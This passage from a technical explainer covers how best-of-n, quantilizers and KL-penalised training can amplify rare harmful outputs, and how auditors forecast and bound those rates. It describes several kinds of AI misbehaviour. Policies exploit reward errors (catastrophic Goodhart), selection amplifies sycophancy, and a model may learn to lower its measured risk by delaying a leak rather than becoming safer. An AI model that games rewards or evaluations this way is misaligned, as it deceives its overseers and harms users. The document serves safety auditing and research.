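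With a limit of 20 nats of divergence from the base model, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5 each time, and short turns left room for more of them. Most of the divergence came at the start, because after a few silences the base model also predicted more silence, so continuing added almost none. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat version in 89% of pairs and over the 10-nat version in 85%.

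With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the imitator does only about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps ignoring remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the imitator produces this behaviour more often than people do. But they did not count such conversations in the training data, so they can only guess at the size of the gap.

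They also trained the policy on conversations twice as long, with the same total KL budget. This halved the divergence per token, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. An auditor given a per-token KL figure should therefore multiply it by the output length before being reassured by it.

The experiment supports the claim that selection can push an imitator into a simple pattern and keep it there with little divergence from the original imitator. It did not test whether the policies with the highest reward are simple in general. The behaviour it produced, a teacher being rude, is also far from catastrophic. The result comes from six training runs on one model, after Cohen and colleagues discarded a seventh that had learned too little.

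### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious imitator as the base policy. It keeps only the hypotheses with substantial weight, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose three hypotheses remain, and they assign a lie probabilities of 0, 0.1% and 1%. The imitator then gives the lie a probability of 0 and the honest answer a probability of 99%. The remaining 1% of the time, it asks a person what to do.

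If the true description of the demonstrator is among the hypotheses kept, the imitator never gives an act more probability than the demonstrator does. A KL limit measured from the imitator is then at least as strict as one measured from the demonstrator. The true description stays in the set with high probability if the cut-off is low enough, but a lower cut-off keeps more hypotheses, and the imitator asks for help more often when they disagree more. The probability that it asks for help still falls towards zero over time.

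Nobody can run this imitator either, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation they would trust where a catastrophe is possible. They suggest a group of separately trained models might be a step towards one. Even a perfect version would only reduce the policy's rate of harm to the demonstrators' own, which selection can still amplify.

### Forecasting the most dangerous query

The simplest way to measure the base rate is to sample outputs from the policy and count the harmful ones. If all of 30,000 sampled outputs are harmless, the 3/N rule puts the average rate below 1 in 10,000. But establishing the same limit separately for each of 1,000 prompts would take 30 million outputs, and no test set contains every prompt that users will write.

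In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast the risk from prompts that nobody has tested. They start with a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour in question. An auditor learns more from this probability than from one answer, because two queries may both get a harmless reply even though one would get a harmful reply once in a hundred tries and the other once in a billion.

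There are several ways to measure it. One is to draw many answers to the same query and count. If the harmful output is one exact sentence, it is enough to multiply the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens, which takes a single pass through the model but misses every other way of putting the same thing. The forecast then works as follows:

1. Draw m test queries from the same source as the queries expected in use, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
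2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Give the i-th highest a rarity of i/(m + 1), an estimate of the share of all queries that score above it.
4. Fit a straight line, log(rarity) = aψ + b, to the ten points.
5. Extend the line to a rarity of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use. This gives the score ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
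6. Convert back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) to get the forecast for the most dangerous of the n queries.

The line assumes that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest elicitation probability by the same fraction. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−3. The exponent, ignoring its minus sign, has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. The forecast would then put it at 2.25 for one query in 10,000 and about 1.69 for one in 100,000, so the worst query in 100,000 would get a harmful answer about 2% of the time. The reason to expect a line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, in which the largest values from many different distributions follow one of a few common shapes.

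Jones and colleagues tested the forecast on up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

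Keeping the top tenth can make a behaviour at most ten times more common, so a forecast error of one order of magnitude is as large as the biggest increase this selection can cause. The average error over all settings was larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Most of these tests also used the probability of one exact sentence. A smaller test counted useful instructions in any wording, and in that test the forecast correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

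The number to forecast depends on the decision. For the most exposed users, it is the chance of a harmful answer to the worst query. For a harm that must not happen even once, it is the chance of at least one harmful answer across all queries. If each query gets one answer, this is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the chance that the answer to query i is harmful. With 10,000 queries at only 1 in 10,000 each, it comes to 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this overall chance, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 queries.

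### When the forecast fails

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

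They trace the errors to two assumptions: that the line stays straight out to the number of queries expected in use, and that the test set contains the kinds of query that turn out to be most dangerous. The second assumption fails easily when harm is concentrated in rare conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 carries all the risk, a test set of 900 has about a 41% chance of containing none, while 90,000 queries in use will contain about 90. A line fitted only to the scores of harmless conversations can't be used to predict the harmful kind.

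Schwarzer and Niekum also find an error in the other direction: the usual way of assigning rarities to the ten highest scores tends to make the forecast slightly too high. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. This bias does not provide a safety margin, because its size depends on the sample and the error from a missing kind of query can easily outweigh it.

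Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst scores are easier to forecast. During fine-tuning, they split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, and train the model so that the forecast from the test set matches the worst scores in the simulated deployment. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not trained on. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model cut the error by a factor of 3.2. Training must include the right kinds of dangerous prompt, so the method doesn't help with kinds nobody has thought of. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by delaying a leak until later in the reply.

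Angell and colleagues had better results when they predicted the worst query from estimates of harm in any wording. They used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the risk of the other 70%, and the predictions closely matched the measured risk. But the split was random, so nearly every original request had rewordings in both groups, which made the test easier than predicting the risk of a new kind of request.

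### Estimating rates too low to sample

Importance sampling makes rare harm cheaper to measure by drawing from a different model that does it often, and then correcting for the difference. If p(x) is the probability of output x under the policy and q(x) its probability under the substitute, the estimate from k outputs is

rate ≈ (1/k) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful outputs

Suppose the policy does harm in 1 of every 10,000 outputs and the substitute does harm in half of its outputs, with the same mix of harmful outputs. Each harmful output from the substitute then counts as 1/5,000. If the auditor draws 500 outputs from the substitute, about 250 are harmful, and they add up to 250/5,000, or 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000. If the auditor had drawn the 500 outputs from the policy itself, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no harm.

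Angell and colleagues build the substitute by modifying the policy. They record the policy's internal activations on safe and unsafe examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add a multiple of it as the policy writes, which pushes it towards harmful answers. To keep the substitute close to the original policy, they either mix in the original's predictions or switch to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, where the prompts were harmless.

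The estimate is correct on average, but a single run can be far off. If half of the policy's harm is a kind that the substitute rarely produces, most runs will miss it and give about half the true rate. The comparison with direct sampling also left out every query for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harm, so estimates far below 1 in 10,000, such as the one in a million for Phi-4, have not been checked directly. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and when harm is rare, the judge's false alarms can outnumber the real cases, just as a classifier's can in a corpus.

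*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) uses sampling methods from statistical physics for the same purpose. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments measure how readable a small story-writing model's text is, so the approach has not yet been shown to work on harmful behaviour.

Sometimes a policy does harm only on a rare input that is too hard to find by searching. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the extreme example of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles any input into a fixed-length code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate because the outputs behave like random numbers. ARC hopes to estimate the probability of a network's rare outputs in a similar way, by studying its internal activations instead of searching for an input that causes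 a failure.

This approach is called activation extrapolation. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes a version that records the activations just before the model chooses a token and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part. 10,000 records yield 100 million artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token of interest.

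ARC compared activation extrapolation with importance sampling over inputs on small language models with one, two and four layers. The methods estimated how often random inputs would make a given token the model's most likely output, for true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use as much computation as about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for direct sampling to find most of these events. Importance sampling did best, and activation extrapolation came second.

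That ranking depends on how the errors are scored. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the rare event and so estimated its probability as zero, which would have received an infinite penalty under ARC's scoring rule. ARC therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a rule that gives estimates of zero a large but finite penalty. They confirmed that importance sampling often estimates zero for the rarest events, while activation extrapolation tends to estimate too high.

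Parulekar and Liu add a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, copies them, and varies the copies at random. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally, this method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with activation extrapolation on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, activation extrapolation did best because it erred toward overestimating.

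ARC's follow-up, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), uses no samples. Its method starts from a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer of the network changes that description. With about as much computation as 5,700 direct samples would take, the method estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with an error below 30%. But these were simple networks with random weights, and extending the method to trained networks is an open problem.

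For a deployed language model, the available methods are direct sampling and importance sampling on whole answers, because activation-based methods have so far handled only single tokens in very small models. If the sample contains no harmful answers, the auditor should use the upper confidence limit as the base rate, because zero multiplied by any amplification factor is still zero.

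## The most that each selection method can amplify

Once an auditor has a base rate, or an upper limit on it, the next step is to calculate the ceiling, which is the most a selection method could amplify the behaviour if every harmful output outranked every safe one. No method can multiply a rate p by more than 1/p, since at that point every output is harmful. A behaviour with a base rate of 1 in 10,000 can therefore become at most 10,000 times as common. Selection methods differ in how close they can come to that limit.

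### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced quantilizers in 2015 as a safer alternative to always choosing the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer samples from the top-scoring fraction q of the base policy's outputs and keeps their relative probabilities, so each output that falls entirely within that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely. A common output that straddles the cut-off gets only the leftover probability, so its likelihood is multiplied by less than 1/q.

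A quantilizer with q set to 0.01 can raise the frequency of a harmful behaviour from a base rate of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. If q is as small as the base rate, every action the quantilizer takes may be harmful.

Because the limit applies to each output separately, it also applies to any group of outputs and to any measure of harm. This is Taylor's guarantee:

average harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average harm under the base policy

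Average harm is the sum, over all outputs, of each output's probability times the harm it does. The quantilizer multiplies each probability by at most 1/q, so it also multiplies average harm by at most 1/q. According to MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, picking from the top 10% of actions therefore does at most ten times as much harm on average as following the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% does at most a hundred times as much.

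The designer doesn't have to know which outputs are harmful or how harmful they are. If all of a base policy's mistakes together cost a company $2 per 1,000 answers, a quantilizer that picks from the top tenth will cost it at most $20 per 1,000, whatever reward is used to rank the answers.

Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same guarantee earns a higher reward. Suppose a designer wants average harm to be at most five times the base policy's, for every possible measure of harm. Some measures count only a single output as harmful, so the policy can't make any output more than five times as likely as the base policy does. To earn the most reward within that limit, the policy gives the top-scoring output as much probability as it can, then the next one, until the probability runs out. If the base policy has ten equally likely outputs that score 1 to 10, a quantilizer with q = 0.2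 does this by choosing at random between the 9 and the 10, for an average of 9.5. Always choosing the 10 would raise the average by half a point, but it would make harm ten times as common if the 10 were the harmful output.

A developer can build a quantilizer by drawing 100 outputs, ranking them by reward, and returning one of the top ten at random. On average, 100p of the draws are harmful. Even if all of them reach the top ten, each has a 1 in 10 chance of being returned, so the chance of a harmful answer is at most 10p. Sampling takes more compute as q shrinks, since a quantilizer with q = 0.0001 needs at least 10,000 draws for every answer. A new model trained on the top tenth of the demonstrations takes less compute to run, but the 10p limit then holds only as far as the model copies them accurately.

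Conditioning on success has a similar limit. It can amplify a behaviour by at most 1 divided by the average success rate, because an output's chance of success can't exceed 1. For a task where people succeed once in a hundred tries, the maximum is a factor of 100.

### When a quantilizer loses its guarantee

Taylor's guarantee concerns harm, which can't be negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks what happens when the score can also miss benefits. In Carey's set-up, the designer's true goal is the sum of an explicit reward (the score) and an implicit reward (everything the score leaves out). The demonstrations must be adequate, meaning that their average implicit reward is at least −k for some known k. Carey then asks which policy guarantees the best result, whatever the implicit reward is.

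| What the score may miss | Policy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Harms of any size, no benefits | A quantilizer |
| Harms of any size, benefits up to a limit | A quantilizer, with a weaker guarantee |
| Harms up to a limit, benefits of any size | Imitation, or always taking the top-scoring action |
| Harms and benefits of any size | Imitation |

If the score misses only harms, a quantilizer's average implicit loss is at most k/q. If the score also misses benefits, this guarantee is weaker because those benefits can offset harm in the average. Suppose 90% of demonstrations earn an implicit bonus of 1 and the other 10% do harm worth −9.1. The average is only −0.01. If the harmful tenth also scores highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 selects only from that tenth, so its average is −9.1. This is the worst case in Carey's formula, −k/q − c(1 − q)/q, where c is the largest possible bonus.

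The quantilizer made average losses 910 times as large but harmful acts only ten times as common, raising their rate from 10% to 100%. The 1/q limit on how often a harmful act occurs holds in all of Carey's cases because a count of harmful acts can't be negative. An auditor should therefore count harms separately instead of relying on demonstrations whose results were acceptable on average.

When harms have a limit but benefits don't, every top-scoring output could be harmful, and a few enormous bonuses elsewhere in the data could hide this. A quantilizer could then cause the maximum harm. Always taking the top-scoring action can cause no more harm than that and earns a higher score, so it has the better guarantee, though imitation is better than both if k is small enough.

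If there is no limit on how harmful or beneficial an act can be, every policy except exact imitation can lose any amount. Any other policy does some acts more often than the demonstrators and others less often. If the acts it does more often were enormously harmful and the others enormously beneficial, the harm and benefit could cancel out in the demonstrations but not in the policy. MIRI gives a similar warning about settings where ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad. Emergency surgery may be one, since a routine decision can save or kill a patient.

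If a policy ever takes an action that the base policy never takes, there is no guarantee about how harmful it will be, because the demonstrations contain no information about that action's harm. Carey extends this criticism to algorithms that add a reward for similarity to the demonstrations and then choose a single action. When there are very many possible actions, each is very rare under the base policy, so always choosing the same one multiplies its probability enormously.

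### Best-of-n

Best-of-n can return a harmful answer only if at least one of its n draws is harmful. The chance that all n are safe is (1 − p)^n, so the harmful share after selection is at most

1 − (1 − p)^n

The share reaches this ceiling when every harmful answer outscores every safe one. With two or more draws it is always below np, so the amplification factor is always below n. For a base rate of 1 in 10,000:

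| Draws (n) | Simple limit, np | Ceiling on the harmful share | Largest amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.16% | 0.16% | just under 16 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.0% | 99.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% | 952 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 63% | 6,321 |
| 100,000 | above 100% | 99.995% | just under 10,000 |

The simple limit np is accurate enough below about 10%. Above that, many sets of draws contain more than one harmful answer, and the extra ones make no difference.

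Best-of-10 can amplify an output almost as much as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, which makes everything in the top tenth exactly ten times as common. Best-of-10 approaches a factor of ten only for the very highest scores, and about 35% of the time it returns an answer from below the top tenth. It makes outputs that score above roughly the 77th percentile more common, so it can amplify some mediocre harmful answers that the quantilizer would eliminate.

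Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive the exact probability that best-of-n returns a particular answer, including when answers repeat. Let L be the share of the base policy's outputs that score strictly lower than this answer, and M the share that score no higher. Best-of-n multiplies the answer's base probability by

M^(n−1) × [1 + L/M + (L/M)² + … + (L/M)^(n−1)]

M^(n−1) is at most 1, and the sum in brackets has n terms, none larger than 1, so the whole expression is at most n. It comes close to n only for answers that are both rare and among the highest-scoring. Suppose the base policy gives a stock reply 30% of the time and the reward model scores it above everything else. Best-of-16 gives that reply 99.7% of the time, which is only 3.3 times as often.

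A behaviour can become common even when the ceiling on its amplification factor is low. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* works through an example with five possible outputs. The base policy produces a worthless one half the time, and a faulty score ranks it first. Best-of-n can at most double its frequency, but eight draws bring it above 99%.

A different faulty score in the same example gives the top rank to a poor output with a base rate of 1 in 200. As n grows, the average true quality first rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 once n is large enough to find the poor output regularly. A developer who tested only small values of n would see only the improvement.

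The benefit of increasing n also shrinks as n grows. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the reward model scores the best-of-n answer higher than a single answer from the base policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time. Raising n from 16 to 1,000 increases that limit from 94% to 99.9%, while the limit on the share of harmful answers rises about sixtyfold.

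The p in the formula is the rate for one prompt. An auditor who knows only the average rate across prompts can put that into the formula and get a valid ceiling on the average harmful share. The ceiling rises more slowly as p increases, so concentrating the risk in a few prompts can only lower the average, as it did in the customer-service example. Finding the ceiling for the most dangerous prompt requires that prompt's own rate. The same is true of quantilizers.

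Drawing n answers for every query takes a lot of compute, so Sessa and colleagues train a model to produce answers with the best-of-n probabilities in a single draw. The limit on amplification applies to those target probabilities, which the trained model may not match exactly, so a developer who trains such a model should measure its rate of harm again.

### Reward-tilted policies

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an exact solution, which Shapira and colleagues use to analyse how training changes behaviour:

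new probability = base probability × e^(βr) / Z

Dividing by Z, the average of e^(βr) over the base policy's outputs, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A policy of this form is called reward-tilted. Training algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) approximate it if they run almost to convergence on a flexible enough model.

If rewards have no upper limit, a harmful output can score high enough to crowd out everything else, and the only ceiling is 1/p. If every reward lies between 0 and some maximum R, the worst case is that all harmful outputs score R and all safe ones score 0. The harmful share is then

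p × e^(βR) / (1 − p + p × e^(βR))

Tilting thus multiplies the odds of harm by at most e^(βR). For a base rate of 1 in 10,000:

| βR | e^(βR) | Ceiling on the harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.027% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.074% |
| 5 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 7 | 1,097 | 9.9% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 69% |
| 20 | 485 million | 99.998% |

A filter that keeps the top tenth has about the same ceiling as a βR of 2.3, and best-of-1,000 has about the same ceiling as a βR of 7. If a developer multiplies the penalty by β, as Lambert does, the relevant quantity is R/β rather than βR. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, R/β is 10 and the ceiling is 69%.

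The ceiling depends on the units of the reward. Doubling every score without changing β squares e^(βR), which can raise a ceiling of 1.5% to 69%. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking of outputs. Sessa and colleagues show that best-of-n is itself a reward-tilted policy with β equal to n − 1. In that policy, an output's reward is essentially the logarithm of the share of outputs that score no higher than it does, and rescaling the scores doesn't change that share.

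Many reward models have no fixed range of scores. A developer can impose one by clipping, which raises any score below a chosen minimum to that minimum and lowers any score above a chosen maximum to that maximum. If the maximum is three points above the minimum and β is 1, clipping limits the odds of harm to about 20 times their base value. However, an excellent output then earns no more reward than one that just reaches the maximum.

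### Why a KL limit protects less

Developers often limit the KL divergence from the base policy, or report it as evidence that the policy hasn't changed much. A KL limit also implies an upper bound on harm, but this bound is much higher than the best-of-n bound at the same divergence.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. Earlier papers had treated this formula as exact. It is nearly exact when the base policy is unlikely to give the same answer twice, as is usual with long text, but it can be far too high when there are few possible answers. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is.

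Suppose another policy also has a divergence of 5.91 nats. To find the most harm it could do, sort all outputs into two groups, harmful and safe. The cheapest way to reach a harmful share a, in terms of KL divergence, is to scale up every harmful output by the same factor and scale down every safe output by the same factor. The divergence is then

KL = a × ln(a/p) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))

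For p = 0.0001 and a = 0.707, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Harmful outputs become 0.707/0.0001, or 7,070, times as likely. The logarithm of 7,070 is 8.864, and multiplying by 0.707 gives 6.267.
2. Safe outputs become 0.293/0.9999, or about 0.293, times as likely. The logarithm is −1.227, and multiplying by 0.293 gives −0.360.
3. The total is 5.907 nats, just within the limit.

This policy produces the harmful behaviour about 71% of the time, while best-of-1,000 can produce it at most 9.5% of the time. Even at that ceiling, only about 0.56 of best-of-1,000's 5.91 nats of divergence come from the shift from safe to harmful outputs. The rest comes from preferring some outputs to others within the safe and harmful groups. A KL limit restricts only the total divergence, so a policy can use all of it to shift from safe to harmful outputs.

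| Draws (n) | KL divergence, at most | Ceiling for best-of-n | Ceiling for any policy with that KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 0.16% | 26% |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | 1.0% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 9.5% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 nats | 63% | 92% |

The gap is widest at the small values of n that developers usually choose. With a budget of 9.21 nats (−ln p), the policy can do the harm every time, so the smaller of the two budgets in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, 10 nats, would not limit this harm. Even with 0.01 nats, a policy can do the harm 0.38% of the time, 38 times the base rate, and with 1 nat it can do it 16% of the time.

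A trained policy will approach these ceilings only if the reward favours harmful outputs. If all harmful outputs score 1 and all safe ones score 0, the two-group policy earns the highest reward the KL limit allows, and reward tilting with β of about 10 produces it. If scores also vary widely among safe outputs, the optimiser will use part of the allowed divergence to shift probability among them. Best-of-n, by contrast, gives a harmful output no extra weight for scoring far above the others.

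The incentive can be extreme when a few outputs have enormous rewards. Rewards have a heavy tail if the chance of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t². Rewards above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million outputs. A policy that produces such rewards once in 1,000 outputs raises its average reward by about 20, with a divergence of about 0.01 nats. If those outputs are harmful, the harm has become 100,000 times as common. A policy that produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 outputs has the same gain in average reward, with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats.

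If the enormous rewards come from errors in the score, the policy can earn them while being no more useful than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist, but say that whether training finds one depends on the training dynamics. They think this outcome is more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target than when developers subtract an ordinary penalty.

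They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores roughly followed a normal distribution, which has a light tail. A direct search for high-scoring strings found one so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 nats, and this would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These results make it unlikely that a policy could get unlimited reward from these models with almost no divergence. The results don't lower the 71% ceiling, which doesn't depend on the shape of the reward distribution.

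Heavy-tailed errors also affect quantilizers. Kwa and colleagues show that if reward errors are independent of true quality and have a much heavier tail, the gain in quality from keeping only outputs above a reward threshold shrinks toward zero as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q might then cause up to 1/q times the harm for almost no benefit.

KL divergence also measures only how far a policy has moved, not in which direction. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example with three equally likely outputs, one of which the score overrates. One policy moves 0.28 nats from the base and lowers the overrated output's share from 33% to 15%. Another moves only 0.013 nats and raises it to 40%. The same paper gives a quick, general bound, which implies that a rate of harm can't change by more than √(KL/2). This bound is nearly useless for rare harm. At 0.01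 nats it allows a rise of 7 percentage points, while the two-group formula allows less than 0.4. At 5.91 nats it allows a rise of more than 100 points.

A limit protects better if it penalises large increases in probability more heavily. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a policy from exploiting errors in a reward learned from limited data. They replace it with a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which grows with the average ratio of new to base probability, whereas KL divergence grows with the average logarithm of that ratio. An output that becomes 1,000 times as likely counts as 6.9 in the average of logarithms but as 1,000 in the average of ratios. The change takes one line of code in direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains on human preferences without a separate reward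 model.

Huang and colleagues' guarantees concern reward, but the same two-group calculation shows how much harm a limit on the average ratio would allow. Best-of-1,000 has an average ratio of about 500 over its own outputs. A policy that does the harm with probability a has an average ratio of at least a²/p + (1 − a)²/(1 − p), so a policy limited to an average ratio of 500 can do the harm at most about 22% of the time.

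| Limit, set to the value for best-of-1,000 | Most often a policy could do the 1-in-10,000 harm |
|---|---|
| Average logarithm of the ratio (KL divergence), 5.91 nats | 71% |
| Average ratio, 500 | 22% |
| Largest ratio for any output, 1,000 | 10% |

A limit on the largest ratio is the strictest of these and is the one a quantilizer enforces. It is hard to check on a trained model because the output with the largest ratio may be one that nobody has sampled.

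Developers usually average KL divergence over prompts, which leaves individual prompts even less protected. With an average of 0.1 nats, a policy can diverge from the base policy by 9.21 nats on one prompt in 100 and match it on all the others. On those prompts, a harmful behaviour that the base policy produced once in 10,000 times could occur every time.

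## Estimating the likely amplification from how harm scores

The ceilings assume that every harmful output outscores every safe one, but real harmful outputs can rank anywhere. A rude answer to a customer probably scores near the bottom, while a comforting lie may score near the top. Best-of-100 has the same ceiling for both, an almost hundredfold increase, but it will probably make rude answers rarer and comforting lies more common. To estimate the likely amplification factor, an auditor also needs to measure where harmful outputs rank by reward among the base policy's outputs.

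### The exact change under best-of-n

Best-of-n makes an output n × U^(n−1) times as common, where U is its reward quantile, the share of the base policy's outputs that score no higher. A given draw is selected only if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which happens with probability U^(n−1). The factor of n is there because the output could come from any of the n draws.

| Reward quantile of the harm | n = 2 | n = 20 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
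|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.00004 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 0.6 | about 0 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 16.5 | 37 | 0.04 |
| 0.999 | 2.0 | 19.6 | 91 | 368 |

Amplification can rise and then fall as n grows. A harmful answer at quantile 0.95 usually scores higher than a few competitors, but among 100 draws about five others will score higher than it does. For harm at quantile U, the amplification factor peaks when n is about 1/(1 − U), where it is roughly 37% of n. A test at n = 20 is therefore a poor guide to amplification at n = 100. Harm at quantile 0.95 is 7.5 times as common as in the base policy at n = 20, but less common than in the base policy at n = 100. Harm at quantile 0.999 is almost five times as common at n = 100 as at n = 20.

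The rate of a bad output can fall because a worse one is replacing it. In the five-output example from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a mediocre output with the second-highest score has a base rate of 3.5%. Its share rises to about 65% at n = 59 but falls below 1% by n = 1,000, when the top-scoring output, which is even worse, makes up more than 99% of answers.

Harmful outputs rarely share one quantile, so Shapira and colleagues state the result for any mixture of scores. Let g be 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a safe one. They prove that

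selected rate − base rate = n × Cov(g, U^(n−1))

The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if they tend to be high together. Suppose the base rate is 1 in 10,000, all the harm sits at quantile 0.99, and n is 100:

1. U^99 is about 0.37 for a harmful output, so the average of g × U^99 over all outputs is 0.0001 × 0.37, or 0.000037.
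2. The average of g is 0.0001 and the average of U^99 is 1/100, so the product of the averages is 0.000001.
3. The covariance is 0.000036. Multiplying by 100 gives an increase of 0.0036.
4. The selected rate is 0.0037, or 37 times the base rate.

The formula is exact if no two outputs tie. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives the same weight for a method that trains a model to do well under best-of-n. In that method, the weight determines how strongly each sampled output changes the model.

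### The matching result for reward-tilted policies

For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, Shapira and colleagues prove that

selected rate − base rate = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / (average of e^(βr))

When harm is rare, the amplification factor is close to the average of e^(βr) among harmful outputs divided by its average among safe ones. If β is small, only the average rewards matter, and the factor is about 1 + β × (average harmful reward − average safe reward). For example, if harmful outputs score half a point higher on average and β is 0.2, harm becomes about 10% more common.

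At larger β, a few very high-scoring safe outputs can make harm rarer instead of more common. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every harmful output scores 1, while safe outputs usually score 0 but occasionally score much higher. If one safe output in 100 scores 3, the harm becomes 2.3 times as common at β = 1. At β = 3 it falls to a quarter of its base rate, because selection favours the rare high-scoring safe outputs much more strongly.

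Exchanging the two groups gives a more dangerous case. Suppose all safe outputs score 1, while 99% of harmful outputs score 0 and 1% score 3. At β = 1, harm falls to 0.44 times its base rate, which looks like a success, but at β = 3 it rises to four times its base rate. An auditor who compared only average rewards would predict a decrease at both settings.

### How rater bias gets into the reward

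A reward model learns its scores from raters' choices, so a bias in those choices becomes a gap in the scores. Shapira and colleagues measure the bias on mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the user's false belief and the other corrects it. The bias is the average over all mixed pairs of the log-odds ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters choose the sycophantic answer in a given pair. When raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and there is enough data, this average equals the gap in mean reward between sycophantic and corrective answers.

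A mild preference can have a large effect. If raters choose the sycophantic answer 60% of the time in every mixed pair, the score gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If scores vary for no other reason, reward tilting multiplies the odds of sycophancy by 1.5 at β = 1 and by about 58 at β = 10. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so under the same assumption even a 51% preference would rank every sycophantic answer above all the others and bring amplification to its maximum. Real scores also vary with accuracy, length and tone, so the two groups overlap and the amplification is smaller.

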